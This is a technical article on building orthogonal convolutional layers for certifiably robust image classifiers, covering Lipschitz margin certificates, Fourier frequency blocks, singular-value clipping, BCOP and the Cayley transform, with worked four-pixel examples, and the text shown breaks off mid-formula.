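# Orthogonal convolutions in the Fourier domain: the Cayley transform and the inverse square root

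## What a certified classifier needs from its layers

An orthogonal convolution is a convolutional layer that leaves the length of every input unchanged. Researchers build image classifiers from such layers so that the network never increases the distance between two inputs. The scores the network gives an image then determine, with little computation, a distance within which no change to the image can alter the answer. Making a convolution orthogonal is harder than making an ordinary matrix orthogonal, and two methods use a Fourier transform to do it. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, used the Cayley transform, a classical formula that turns one kind of matrix into an orthogonal one. Layer-wise Orthogonal Training (LOT, 2022) uses the inverse square root of a matrix instead.

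Ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, often invisible to a person, that make the classifier give a different answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) recounts how many defenses withstood the attacks of their day and then failed against better ones. A certificate is a proof that, for a given image, no perturbation up to a stated length changes the answer, so better attacks within that length can't defeat it.

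### From the margin to a guaranteed radius

Length here means the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, written ‖x‖. For an image the entries are the color values of its pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs, or more exactly the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

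A 1-Lipschitz function never stretches a distance.

A classifier computes one score per class and answers with the class that scores highest. The margin M is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that the margin and the Lipschitz constant together give a certificate, and the argument is short. Add a perturbation δ to the image. The scores, taken together as one vector, then move by at most L‖δ‖. For the answer to change, some rival class has to catch up, so the fall a of the top score and the rise b of the rival must add up to at least M. Both are entries of the same vector of changes, which means that a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². Under that limit the sum a + b is largest when the two are equal, at L‖δ‖/√2 each, and it then comes to √2 L‖δ‖. As long as this stays below M, no rival can catch up. The answer is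 therefore safe for every perturbation shorter than

M / (√2 L).

The factor √2 comes from the worst case, in which the movement is divided evenly between two scores. If all of it went into one score, the gap would shrink by only L‖δ‖.

If a network with L = 1 gives an image the scores 2.1 and 1.6 for its two best classes, the margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.5/1.414, or 0.354. Papers in this field usually report results at radii of 36/255 (0.141), 72/255 (0.282) and 108/255 (0.424). This image is certified at the first two but not at the third, which requires a margin of about 0.6. The proof does not rule out a perturbation of length 0.424 that changes the predicted class, but such a perturbation may not exist.

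The √2 can also be derived from the weights of the last layer, which leads to a slightly better certificate. Suppose that everything before the last layer is 1-Lipschitz, and that the last layer computes the score of class i with a row of weights wᵢ. The difference between the scores of classes i and j then has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖. If the rows have length 1 and are orthogonal, that distance is √2, which gives the old formula. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, kept the rows at length 1 but didn't require them to be orthogonal, and divided each score difference by the actual distance between the two rows. Under the orthogonality constraint, changing the row for one class forces changes in all the others, which hurts most when there are many classes.

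The usual test set is CIFAR-10, a collection of color photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 images reserved for testing. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 color values. The radius 36/255 comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which sets it so that a ball of that radius has roughly the volume of the set of perturbations that change each value by at most 2/255. The paper's conversion formula gives 36/255 for 1,024 dimensions, the number of pixels; with all 3,072 values it would give about 63/255. A perturbation of length 36/255 could shift a single color value by 36 of its 255 steps, or every value in the image by about two thirds of a step. These changes are small, and the largest of the three radii is only three times as long.

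Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and with a certificate at that radius. The definition requires correctness separately because a certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable. As Brau and colleagues point out, a network that is confidently wrong about an image has a certificate for the wrong answer. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy at that radius, because some images without a certificate may still be safe.

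The Lipschitz certificate takes one pass through the network and holds with certainty. Randomized smoothing, a rival approach, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote, so its guarantee holds only with high probability.

Multiplying all scores by ten leaves the radius unchanged, because it multiplies both the margin and L by ten. Designers therefore lose nothing by fixing L at 1 and using training to widen the margins. Trockman and Kolter, for example, trained with a loss that penalizes any margin below √2 × 0.5, or about 0.71.

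### Why a cap on each layer is not enough

A network applies its layers in sequence, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of theirs. If f comes first and g second, f stretches the distance between two inputs x and y by at most its own constant, and g then stretches the distance between f(x) and f(y) by at most its own. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each allow a factor of about 58, which would shrink the radius of 0.354 in the example to 0.006.

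The product usually overestimates the network's constant, since the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. For a small network trained in the ordinary way, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the network's actual constant. The remedy is to build every layer with a constant of at most 1, which keeps the product at most 1 at any depth.

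A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of W. The singular values are the factors by which W stretches or shrinks its input along a set of perpendicular directions. Spectral normalization makes the layer 1-Lipschitz by dividing W by its largest singular value. The certificate is then valid, but the other singular values can still be small. If a layer has singular values 1 and 0.1, a signal along the second direction shrinks to a tenth of its length, and five such layers with aligned directions shrink it to a hundred-thousandth. Gradients can shrink in the same way during training, because backpropagation multiplies them at each layer by the transpose of W, which has the same singular values.

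Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, give a small example in which enforcing the cap by rescaling pushes singular values down. The example maximizes 2a + b for a diagonal matrix with entries a and b, neither of them above 1. The best answer is a = b = 1, but each gradient step adds twice as much to a as to b, and each rescaling then divides both by the larger entry. The procedure settles at a = 1 and b = 0.5, which leaves the layer weaker than the constraint requires. In a classifier, this slows training and makes the scores respond less to the input than a Lipschitz constant of 1 permits, which keeps margins small.

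An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = QQᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix, so ‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = ‖x‖² for every x, and all singular values of Q equal 1. Backpropagation multiplies gradients by Qᵀ, which is also orthogonal, so they keep their length. Li and colleagues call this property gradient norm preservation.

A layer with unequal numbers of inputs and outputs can only be semi-orthogonal, which means that its matrix U satisfies either UᵀU = I or UUᵀ = I, but not both. If the layer has more outputs than inputs, UᵀU = I and U preserves the length of every signal. If it has fewer, UUᵀ = I, and U never lengthens a signal but maps some nonzero signals to zero. Gradients pass through the transpose, so the reverse holds for them: a layer with fewer outputs than inputs preserves the length of every gradient, while a layer with more outputs can shrink some gradients, even to zero. In the networks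 that Li and colleagues tested, usually only the first layer had more outputs than inputs.

Requiring all singular values to equal 1, rather than only capping them, could limit which functions a network can compute. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved that it does not when a network with capped weight matrices computes a single output whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. In that case, one can replace each matrix with one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. A classifier's gradient need not have length 1 everywhere, so the theorem does not settle whether the stricter condition limits classifiers. Tsuzuku and colleagues worried that a layer that keeps all singular values near 1 cannot discard useless features, which may be one source of adversarial perturbations. Layers with fewer outputs than inputs do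 discard some directions, which weakens this objection but does not remove it.

### An activation that loses nothing

A network applies an activation function between its linear layers, most commonly ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but zeroing the negative entries shortens the signal, and the gradient loses the corresponding entries on the way back. Anil and colleagues studied single-output networks that combine capped weights with a 1-Lipschitz activation that, like ReLU, acts on each number separately and never decreases. They proved that if the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear and so cannot compute even an absolute value.

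Their solution was GroupSort, which divides the numbers in a layer into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and maps a pair (a, b) to (max(a, b), min(a, b)). For example, it maps (−0.3, 0.8) to (0.8, −0.3), whereas ReLU would return (0, 0.8). MaxMin only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the length of both the signal and the gradient. It is still nonlinear because the order depends on the input.

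One of their experiments separates the effect of the activation from that of the weights. Networks were trained to estimate the Wasserstein distance between real images of handwritten digits and images from a generator. This distance is the largest gap in average output that any 1-Lipschitz function can have between the two collections, so a higher estimate means that a network makes better use of the slope it is allowed. With ReLU and weights constrained only in their largest singular value, the estimate was 0.95. Changing only the activation to MaxMin raised it to 1.36, and changing only the weights, so that all their singular values were 1, raised it to 1.40. Making both changes raised it to 2.16.

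Other standard components can also raise the Lipschitz constant above 1. Batch normalization rescales signals by a factor that can exceed 1, and both Li and colleagues and Trockman and Kolter left it out. A residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output, can raise the constant to 1 plus that of the block. Trockman and Kolter replaced the sum with a weighted average, which keeps the constant at 1 but does not in general preserve gradients.

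### Why a convolution is harder than a matrix

An image inside a network is a stack of channels, each a grid of n by n numbers. A convolution computes every output channel from all the input channels, using a small window of weights, the kernel, that slides over the grid. For a kernel of k by k positions, output channel c at position (i, j) is

Y[c, i, j] = Σ W[c, d, p, q] · X[d, i + p, j + q],

where the sum runs over all input channels d and all positions (p, q) in the window. The operation is linear, so some matrix represents it, and the layer is orthogonal if that matrix is. But the matrix is enormous. With 64 channels in and out and a grid of 32 by 32 it has 65,536 rows and as many columns, while a 3-by-3 kernel contains only 36,864 weights.

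Reshaped kernel orthogonalization (RKO) is a shortcut that works on the kernel itself. At each position, the layer flattens the patch of input under the window into a vector and multiplies it by the same matrix, which has one row per output channel and one column for each combination of input channel and window position. In the example, this reshaped kernel has 64 rows and 576 columns. RKO makes this matrix semi-orthogonal and then divides it by the kernel width k.

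Dividing by k is necessary because patches overlap. Each input value appears in k² patches, so the squared lengths of all patches add up to k² times the squared length of the input. The reshaped kernel does not lengthen any patch, so the output is at most k times as long as the input, and dividing by k makes the Lipschitz constant at most 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved more generally that the Lipschitz constant of a convolution is at least the largest singular value of the reshaped kernel and, if the window moves one position at a time over a large enough image, at most k times that value.

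RKO guarantees only that a layer's singular values are at most 1. Consider a single channel and a 3-by-3 kernel whose nine weights are all 1/3. Written as a row, the kernel has length 1, as RKO requires. RKO then divides it by 3, so each weight becomes 1/9 and the layer averages each neighborhood. This leaves a uniform image unchanged but shrinks a checkerboard of +1 and −1 to a ninth of its length. No other kernel avoids this problem. With equal numbers of input and output channels and a kernel that wraps around at the image's edges, the squared singular values of a 3-by-3 RKO layer always average 1/9, whereas those of an orthogonal layer all equal 1.

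Training can make the spread of singular values worse. When Li and colleagues plotted the singular values of a trained RKO layer, many had moved to zero. Those of their own BCOP layer, which builds orthogonal kernels of a fixed size, stayed at 1 by construction. However, RKO needs little computation, because the amount does not depend on the size of the image, and in Trockman and Kolter's main comparison its certified accuracy came within two percentage points of the Cayley layer's. It is still used: *LipSSD* (2026), an object detector with a controlled Lipschitz constant, applies it to every standard convolution. To preserve length exactly, a layer must control all 65,536 singular values of its full matrix. This is feasible for a convolution that wraps around at the edges, because a Fourier transform splits its matrix into 1,024 separate blocks of 64 by 64.

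## 2018 to 2020: a circular convolution as one small matrix per frequency

The matrix of a circular convolution splits into blocks because shifting a wave around a circle changes only its phase. Take a row of n pixels in which the last pixel is the neighbor of the first. A circular convolution with real weights w₀ to wₙ₋₁ computes

y_t = Σ w_s x_(t−s),

where s runs from 0 to n − 1 and positions wrap around, so that position −1 is position n − 1. The output is a weighted sum of shifted copies of the input. Deep-learning libraries, like the formula for Y in the previous section, read the pixels in the opposite direction, at t + s. This reverses the sign of the imaginary part of every response below and leaves all magnitudes as they are.

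### One channel: one number per frequency

For each k from 0 to n − 1, consider the wave with the value e^(2πikt/n) at position t, which goes through k full cycles on its way around the circle. Shifting it by s pixels multiplies it by e^(−2πiks/n), the same number at every position. The convolution adds up weighted shifts, so it multiplies the whole wave by a single number, the response at frequency k:

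ŵ_k = Σ w_s e^(−2πiks/n).

The discrete Fourier transform writes any input as a sum of these n waves. If x̂_k is the amount of wave k in the input and ŷ_k the amount in the output, then

ŷ_k = ŵ_k x̂_k.

This is the convolution theorem, which replaces a sliding sum, where every output depends on several inputs, with n separate multiplications. Scaled by 1/√n, the Fourier transform also preserves length, so the singular values of the convolution are the magnitudes of its responses, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest of them.

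For example, the kernel (1, 1/2, 0, 0) on a circle of four pixels adds to each pixel half the value of the pixel before it.

| Frequency | Wave on the four pixels | Response | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1, i, −1, −i | 1 − 0.5i | 1.118 |
| 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1, −i, −1, i | 1 + 0.5i | 1.118 |

The convolution enlarges a uniform row by half, because neighboring pixels are equal and their contributions add, and shrinks an alternating row by half, because neighboring pixels have opposite signs and partly cancel. The Lipschitz constant is the largest of the four magnitudes, 1.5. In an orthogonal layer, all four would equal 1.

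On an image of n by n pixels, a wave has a vertical frequency u and a horizontal frequency v, so there are n² frequencies. The argument is otherwise the same.

### Many channels: one matrix per frequency

A layer with several channels contains a separate one-channel convolution for every pair of an input and an output channel, and each output channel adds up the results from all the input channels. At a given frequency, each of these convolutions multiplies by one number. Put the numbers into a matrix Ŵ(u,v) with one row per output channel and one column per input channel, and list the amounts of the wave in the input channels as a vector x̂(u,v). Then

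ŷ(u,v) = Ŵ(u,v) x̂(u,v).

The matrix Ŵ(u,v) is the frequency block. For a 3-by-3 kernel it is a sum of nine matrices, one for each position in the window:

Ŵ(u,v) = Σ W_pq e^(−2πi(up+vq)/n),

where W_pq holds the weights at position (p, q) for all pairs of channels. Different frequencies never mix, but the channels within a block do, so the sizes of its entries no longer give the Lipschitz constant. A 2-by-2 block filled with ones has entries of magnitude 1 and singular values of 2 and 0.

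Trockman and Kolter prove the same fact for the full matrix C of the layer. With two channels on four pixels, C has eight rows and eight columns and consists of four 4-by-4 parts, one per pair of channels. A Fourier transform of each channel makes every part diagonal, which leaves 16 nonzero entries scattered over the matrix. Reordering the rows and columns by frequency gathers them into four 2-by-2 blocks along the diagonal. In general, with as many output channels as input channels,

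C = F* D F, where D = diag(D₁, D₂, …, D_N) and N = n².

Here F stands for the Fourier transform of every channel followed by the reordering, the blocks D₁ to D_N are the frequency blocks, and the star denotes the conjugate transpose, which for a real matrix is the ordinary transpose. F preserves length, so F F* = I and

CᵀC = F* D*D F.

The left side is the identity exactly when D*D is, which happens exactly when D_k*D_k = I for every block. A square complex matrix with this property is unitary, so a circular convolution is orthogonal if and only if all its frequency blocks are unitary. If the numbers of input and output channels differ, the blocks are rectangular, and the same argument shows that the layer is semi-orthogonal exactly when the blocks all have orthonormal columns or all have orthonormal rows.

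### Opposite frequencies

In the table, the responses at frequencies 1 and 3 differ only in the sign of the imaginary part. More generally, for every kernel with real weights, the block at (−u, −v) is the entrywise complex conjugate of the block at (u, v), where frequency indices wrap around. The two blocks therefore have the same singular values, and about half of the blocks determine the whole layer.

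On a 32 by 32 grid, the four frequencies whose coordinates are each 0 or 16 are their own opposites, so their blocks are real. The other 1,020 form 510 pairs, which leaves 514 blocks to compute. Software for Fourier transforms of real data keeps a rectangle of 32 by 17, or 544 frequencies, and the code that Trockman and Kolter published makes only those blocks orthogonal. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (Margaryan and Hamelryck, 2026) trains the numbers in this half of the spectrum directly, so its layers store no ordinary kernel and don't need to transform one at every training step.

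Any change to the blocks must preserve their conjugate symmetry, because only a symmetric set of blocks belongs to a real kernel. If the response 1 − 0.5i in the example were changed to 1 and its partner stayed at 1 + 0.5i, the first weight of the kernel would become 1 + 0.125i, and the layer would turn real images into complex ones. A procedure preserves the symmetry if replacing a block with its conjugate also replaces the result with its conjugate. Any formula that combines a block with its conjugate transpose through sums, products and inverses, with real coefficients, has this property. Trockman and Kolter could therefore prove that their layer's output is exactly real, although the computation uses complex matrices.

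### Exact singular values, and the attempt to clip them

Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) used the block structure to compute a layer's singular values efficiently in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*. They proved that the singular values of the layer are those of all its frequency blocks taken together, and credited Bibi and colleagues with independently finding a closely related result. Their program does the computation in two lines. The first pads the kernel with zeros to the size of the image and transforms it, and the second computes the singular values of every block. For a 32 by 32 grid, this takes about a million times fewer operations than decomposing the full matrix, not counting the transform, which takes comparatively few. Earlier researchers had used approximations, such as the largest singular value of the reshaped kernel.

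*LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) builds on this method by replacing the fast Fourier transform with local Fourier analysis, which computes the blocks from the kernel's few weights. It also provides the singular vectors when needed.

Sedghi and colleagues applied their program to a standard image classifier, a residual network trained without any constraint on singular values. Most of its convolutional layers had at least 10,000 singular values of 1 or more. To reduce such values, they proposed clipping, which decomposes each block into its singular values and directions, lowers every singular value above a chosen limit to that limit, and reassembles the block. Among all matrices with no singular value above the limit, the result is the nearest to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. It is still a circular convolution because clipping changes each block separately.

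The trouble is the size of the kernel. Clipping the four-pixel example at 1 changes the magnitudes from 1.5, 1.118, 0.5 and 1.118 to 1, 1, 0.5 and 1. Transforming back gives the kernel

(0.822, 0.349, −0.072, −0.099),

which covers the entire circle, whereas the original covered two pixels. On an image, a clipped 3-by-3 kernel can likewise spread over all n by n positions. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) illustrates the conflict with the smallest possible kernel. A one-channel kernel with a single weight always has equal singular values, so no kernel of that size can realize a clipped set whose values differ.

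Sedghi and colleagues returned to a small kernel by setting all weights outside the original window to zero. In the example this leaves (0.822, 0.349, 0, 0), and the response at frequency 0 rises to 1.171, above the limit of 1 again. Each further round of clipping and zeroing halves the excess here, so the response falls to 1.085, then 1.043, and approaches 1 without reaching it. In general, alternating projections of this kind converge to a small kernel that satisfies the limit.

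Sedghi and colleagues wanted to improve ordinary accuracy, and a rough limit on the singular values was enough for that. They ran one round of clipping and zeroing every 100 training steps on a 32-layer residual network. Its error on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.2% to 5.3% with a limit of 0.5 and to 5.5% with a limit of 1, but rose to 6.7% with a limit of 0.1. Clipping the singular values of the reshaped kernel gave the same best error, so the exact method was no more accurate, but it was faster. With clipping at every step, 10,000 batches took 11,004 seconds with the exact method and 14,490 with the reshaped kernel, probably because a graphics processor can decompose the exact method's many small blocks in parallel.

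A certificate requires a bound that holds. When Li and colleagues tested clipping in certified classifiers, they ran 50 rounds after every 100 updates to make the bound tight, and Trockman and Kolter also found that about 50 rounds were necessary. Li and colleagues left clipping out of a larger experiment on estimating Wasserstein distances because they considered it computationally intractable.

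Clipping lowers large singular values but never raises small ones, so even unlimited rounds do not make a layer orthogonal. In the example, the response of 0.5 at frequency 2 stays at 0.5 after the first clipping and falls to 0.474 after the first zeroing. Li and colleagues plotted the singular values of one layer, where most started near 0.5 and training moved some up toward 1.

### BCOP: orthogonal kernels of a fixed size

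One could instead build a small kernel that is orthogonal from the start, but with a single channel there are very few such kernels. If the kernel on four pixels is (a, b, 0, 0), its responses at frequencies 0 and 2 are a + b and a − b. Orthogonality requires both to have magnitude 1, which happens only if one weight is 0 and the other is 1 or −1. Such a layer can only shift the row, reverse its sign, or both.

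Two channels offer more. Suppose a layer leaves the first channel in place and shifts the second by one pixel. It moves values around without changing them, so it preserves length, and its block at frequency k is diagonal with the entries 1 and e^(−2πik/4), which is unitary. Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization (BCOP), the method of Li and colleagues, generalizes this step. It uses a symmetric projector, a matrix P with P = P² = Pᵀ, which projects the channel values at a pixel onto some subspace. The step leaves the projected part Px where it is and shifts the remainder, (I − P)x, by one pixel. At a frequency where a one-pixel shift multiplies the wave by e^(−iθ), the block is

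P + e^(−iθ)(I − P).

Because P(I − P) = 0, the product of this block with its conjugate transpose is P + (I − P) = I, so the block is unitary for any subspace.

Each step widens the kernel by one pixel in one direction. A 3-by-3 kernel takes two vertical and two horizontal steps, which alternate, and an orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels at every pixel. Training adjusts this matrix and the four subspaces. The program multiplies the steps out into one ordinary kernel, so it needs no Fourier transform, and the amount of computation needed to construct the kernel does not depend on image size.

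On the larger of two test networks, BCOP classified 72.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and reached a certified accuracy of 58.3% at radius 36/255. Spectral normalization reached 67.5% and 53.6% on the same network. To check whether the convolutions were learning something useful, Li and colleagues froze the convolutional layers at their random starting values and trained only the rest. Certified accuracy dropped to 27.5%.

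BCOP has two limits, and the one that hinders training more comes from its projectors. A projector's rank, the dimension of its subspace, is a whole number, so gradual changes to the weights cannot alter it. The orthogonal convolutions therefore fall into disconnected pieces, and gradient descent stays in the piece where it started. For 2-by-2 kernels with n channels, Li and colleagues proved that there are at least 2(n + 1)² pieces, or 8,450 for 64 channels. To address this, they fix every rank at half the number of channels. They proved that a layer with 2n channels under this restriction can reproduce every layer that the unrestricted construction yields with n channels, but it needs four times as many parameters. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021), which proposed a rival layer, lists these extra parameters among BCOP's drawbacks. It adds that errors in the projectors can pass into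 the finished kernel, and that BCOP guarantees no bound on these errors.

BCOP also covers only some of the orthogonal convolutions. In one dimension, such steps can produce every orthogonal kernel of a given size, but in two dimensions they cannot. A 2-by-2 kernel consists of four matrices, A₁ and A₂ in the top row and A₃ and A₄ in the bottom row. Orthogonality requires, among other things, that A₁A₂ᵀ + A₃A₄ᵀ = 0, but BCOP always makes A₁A₂ᵀ itself zero. Li and colleagues found an orthogonal kernel with two channels for which A₁A₂ᵀ is not zero, so a single BCOP layer cannot produce it. They called this counterexample fairly uninteresting, because taking the horizontal step before the vertical one produces it, as do two BCOP layers in a row. They left open whether reordering the steps would yield all orthogonal kernels in two dimensions. The counterexample gives little reason to think that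 a deep network loses accuracy without the missing kernels.

### Inverting a convolution

The frequency blocks also make it possible to invert a convolution. In the original pixels this is hard, since the inverse of a small kernel usually extends over the whole image. In the Fourier domain one inverts each block separately, provided that none of them is singular. *Emerging Convolutions for Generative Normalizing Flows* (2019) used the decoupling of frequencies to build invertible layers for normalizing flows, which are generative models that have to run backward as well as forward. For c channels and an image of h by w pixels, *Woodbury Transformations for Deep Generative Flows* (2020) gives the cost of such a layer as

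O(c²hw log(hw) + c³hw).

The first term comes from transforming the kernel, and the second from the matrix computation at every frequency.

The closest forerunner of the Cayley layer came from one of its two authors. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, studied networks whose output z solves an equation,

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b),

where x is the input, σ the activation function, and W, U and b are the trained weights. Solving it amounts to applying the same layer infinitely often. For an arbitrary W there may be no solution, or several. Winston and Kolter guaranteed exactly one by writing W as

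W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ,

with a fixed m > 0 and with A and B free. Their preferred solver multiplies repeatedly by the inverse of I + α(I − W), where α is a step size. If A and B are circular convolutions with frequency blocks A_k and B_k, that inverse splits into the inverses of the small matrices

(1 + αm)I + α(A_k*A_k − B_k + B_k*),

all of which exist. Winston and Kolter computed them with a fast Fourier transform, so the technique of inverting convolutions this way inside a trained network was in place by 2020. They reported that multiplying by the inverse took two to three times as long as an ordinary convolution.

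The term B − Bᵀ is skew-symmetric (transposing it reverses its sign), as the Cayley transform requires of its input. The paper's appendix defines a Cayley operator, 2(I + αF)⁻¹ − I, which equals the Cayley transform when α = 1 and F is skew-symmetric. Winston and Kolter used the operator to find equilibria, but did not require their convolutions to be orthogonal. In a talk titled *How can we leverage FFT-based methods in convolutional networks?*, Kolter said that being able to invert convolutions makes orthogonal convolutions and solvers for fixed-point layers possible.

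In 2020, researchers still lacked a direct map from free parameters to orthogonal convolutions. Such a map would turn any real weights into an orthogonal convolution in one pass, without repeated projections or a choice of ranks. It would also have to be differentiable, so that ordinary gradient descent could adjust the weights without a constraint. The block structure reduces the problem to finding a differentiable formula that produces a unitary matrix from each small frequency block and gives conjugate results for conjugate blocks.

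## 2021: the Cayley transform applied at each frequency

The formula that Trockman and Kolter chose is the Cayley transform, which the mathematician Arthur Cayley published in 1846. It turns a skew-symmetric matrix A into the matrix

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹,

which is always orthogonal. A real matrix is skew-symmetric if Aᵀ = −A. Its diagonal is then zero, and entries that face each other across the diagonal have opposite signs. Any square matrix W yields such a matrix, because W − Wᵀ changes sign when transposed. Frequency blocks are complex, and for them the condition becomes A* = −A. A matrix with this property is skew-Hermitian, and W − W* is skew-Hermitian for every square W. Its Cayley transform is unitary.

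### Why the result preserves length

The proof compares two lengths. For any vector x,

‖(I + A)x‖² = ‖x‖² + x*(A + A*)x + ‖Ax‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖Ax‖²,

because A + A* = 0. Replacing A with −A leaves the right side as it is, so (I − A)x is exactly as long as (I + A)x. The equation also means that (I + A)x is never shorter than x. I + A therefore maps no nonzero vector to zero, and since it is square, it has an inverse. Now take any vector z and let x = (I + A)⁻¹z. Then z = (I + A)x and Qz = (I − A)x, and these two have the same length. Q is a square matrix that preserves every length, which makes it orthogonal if A is real and unitary if A is complex.

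The same equation limits how much the inversion can magnify rounding errors. The usual measure is the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. I + A stretches every vector by a factor of at least 1 and at most √(1 + ‖A‖²), where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A. Its condition number is therefore at most about 1.4 when ‖A‖ is 1 and about 10 when ‖A‖ is 10. The condition number of an arbitrary matrix W has no such bound, since W may be singular or close to it.

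Because I − A equals 2I − (I + A), the formula simplifies to

Q = 2(I + A)⁻¹ − I,

which is the operator that Winston and Kolter had used in 2020 to find equilibria. The transform also undoes itself: A = (I − Q)(I + Q)⁻¹, provided that I + Q has an inverse, or in other words that −1 is not an eigenvalue of Q.

In two dimensions the transform produces rotations. If A has the rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), then Q rotates the plane clockwise by the angle 2 arctan a. With a = 1 this is a quarter turn, which maps (x, y) to (y, −x).

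Neural networks had used the transform before. Helfrich, Willmott and Ye (2017), in *Orthogonal Recurrent Neural Networks with Scaled Cayley Transform*, applied it to the weight matrix of a recurrent network. Such a network multiplies by the same matrix at every step of a sequence, so even a slight stretch or shrinkage compounds. They trained the entries of A directly. Sums of skew-symmetric matrices are skew-symmetric, so an ordinary optimizer can keep adding updates to A without ever making Q less than orthogonal. Differentiating the formula also shows that a small change dA in A changes Q by

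dQ = −½ (I + Q) dA (I + Q).

Backpropagation can thus reuse the Q from the forward pass and needs no second inverse.

### From one matrix to a convolution

One could in principle apply the transform to the full matrix C of a convolutional layer. The skew-symmetric part is easy to get. The transpose of a circular convolution is again a circular convolution, with the kernel mirrored and the roles of input and output channels exchanged, so C − Cᵀ is a convolution with a small kernel. Inverting a matrix with 65,536 rows is the obstacle. In the Fourier domain C = F*DF, where D contains the frequency blocks, and since C is real, Cᵀ = F*D*F. With A = C − Cᵀ, it follows that

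(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = F* (I − D + D*)(I + D − D*)⁻¹ F.

The matrices between F* and F are block-diagonal, so the Cayley transform of the whole layer can be computed one block at a time. For a layer with as many input channels as output channels, the algorithm has five steps.

1. Pad the kernel with zeros to the size of the image and transform it, which gives a block Ŵ at each frequency.
2. At each frequency, compute A = Ŵ − Ŵ*.
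3. Invert I + A and form Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.
4. Transform the input image and multiply its vector x̂ at each frequency by that frequency's Q.
5. Transform the products back into pixels.

Every step is differentiable, so gradient descent can train the weights of the original kernel. The layer is orthogonal for any real values of these weights, without the repeated projections used in clipping or the fixed ranks of BCOP.

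The output is real because steps 2 and 3 preserve the conjugate symmetry between opposite frequencies. The Fourier transform of a real image has the same symmetry, so the products in step 4 have it too. In step 5, each pair of opposite frequencies contributes a number plus its conjugate at every pixel, so the imaginary parts cancel.

Many kernels lead to the same A, because the subtraction in step 2 removes whatever part of the frequency block equals its own conjugate transpose. Adding a symmetric convolution to the kernel therefore does not change the layer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, describes the layer as deriving Q from the frequency block by a bijective transform, but only the step from A to Q is bijective.

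### The example on four pixels

The kernel (1, 1/2, 0, 0) from the previous section has a single channel, so its blocks are single numbers and the conjugate transpose is the conjugate.

| Frequency | Response of the kernel | A | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 − 0.5i | −i | i |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 + 0.5i | i | −i |

At frequency 1, for instance, Q is (1 + i)/(1 − i), which equals i. All four values of Q have magnitude 1, and those at frequencies 1 and 3 are conjugates. Transforming them back gives the real kernel

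(1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

One can check in pixels that this layer is orthogonal. The columns of its matrix are the kernel and its shifted copies, which must have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so each column has length 1. Shifting the kernel by one pixel gives (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, 1/2), and its product with the original is 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 + 1/4 = 0. Shifting it by two pixels gives (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, −1/2), and the product is 1/4 − 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. A shift by three pixels is a shift by one in the other direction, so its product is also 0.

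The kernel covered two pixels and now covers the whole circle, because the inverse of a small convolution usually has no zero weights. On this circle of four pixels, all the weights are equally large, but on a longer circle they shrink with distance. With the same starting weights, 1 and 1/2, a long circle gives a weight of 0.414 at the pixel itself, and weights of magnitude 0.586 at its two neighbors and 0.243 at a distance of two pixels. Each further pixel multiplies the magnitude by 0.414, which leaves about 0.0002 at a distance of ten. Larger starting weights spread the kernel further; with 10 and 5, each pixel multiplies the magnitude by about 0.9.

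The finished kernel is computed for one image size and may not be orthogonal at another. On a circle of five pixels, the kernel (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0) is no longer orthogonal, since its dot product with its own one-pixel shift is −1/4. For another image size, the layer has to recompute the kernel from the trained weights.

### The size of the weights

Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the layer. The starting kernel (0.1, 0.05, 0, 0) becomes

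(0.990, −0.099, 0.010, 0.099),

which hardly alters its input. The kernel (10, 5, 0, 0) becomes

(0.010, −0.099, 0.990, 0.099),

which is nearly a shift by two pixels. The three starting kernels have the same shape and differ only in size, yet the layers do quite different things. (The polar factor, which LOT uses, stays the same when all weights grow by a common positive factor.)

Trockman and Kolter gave the size a parameter of its own. They write the kernel as

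W = g V / ‖V‖,

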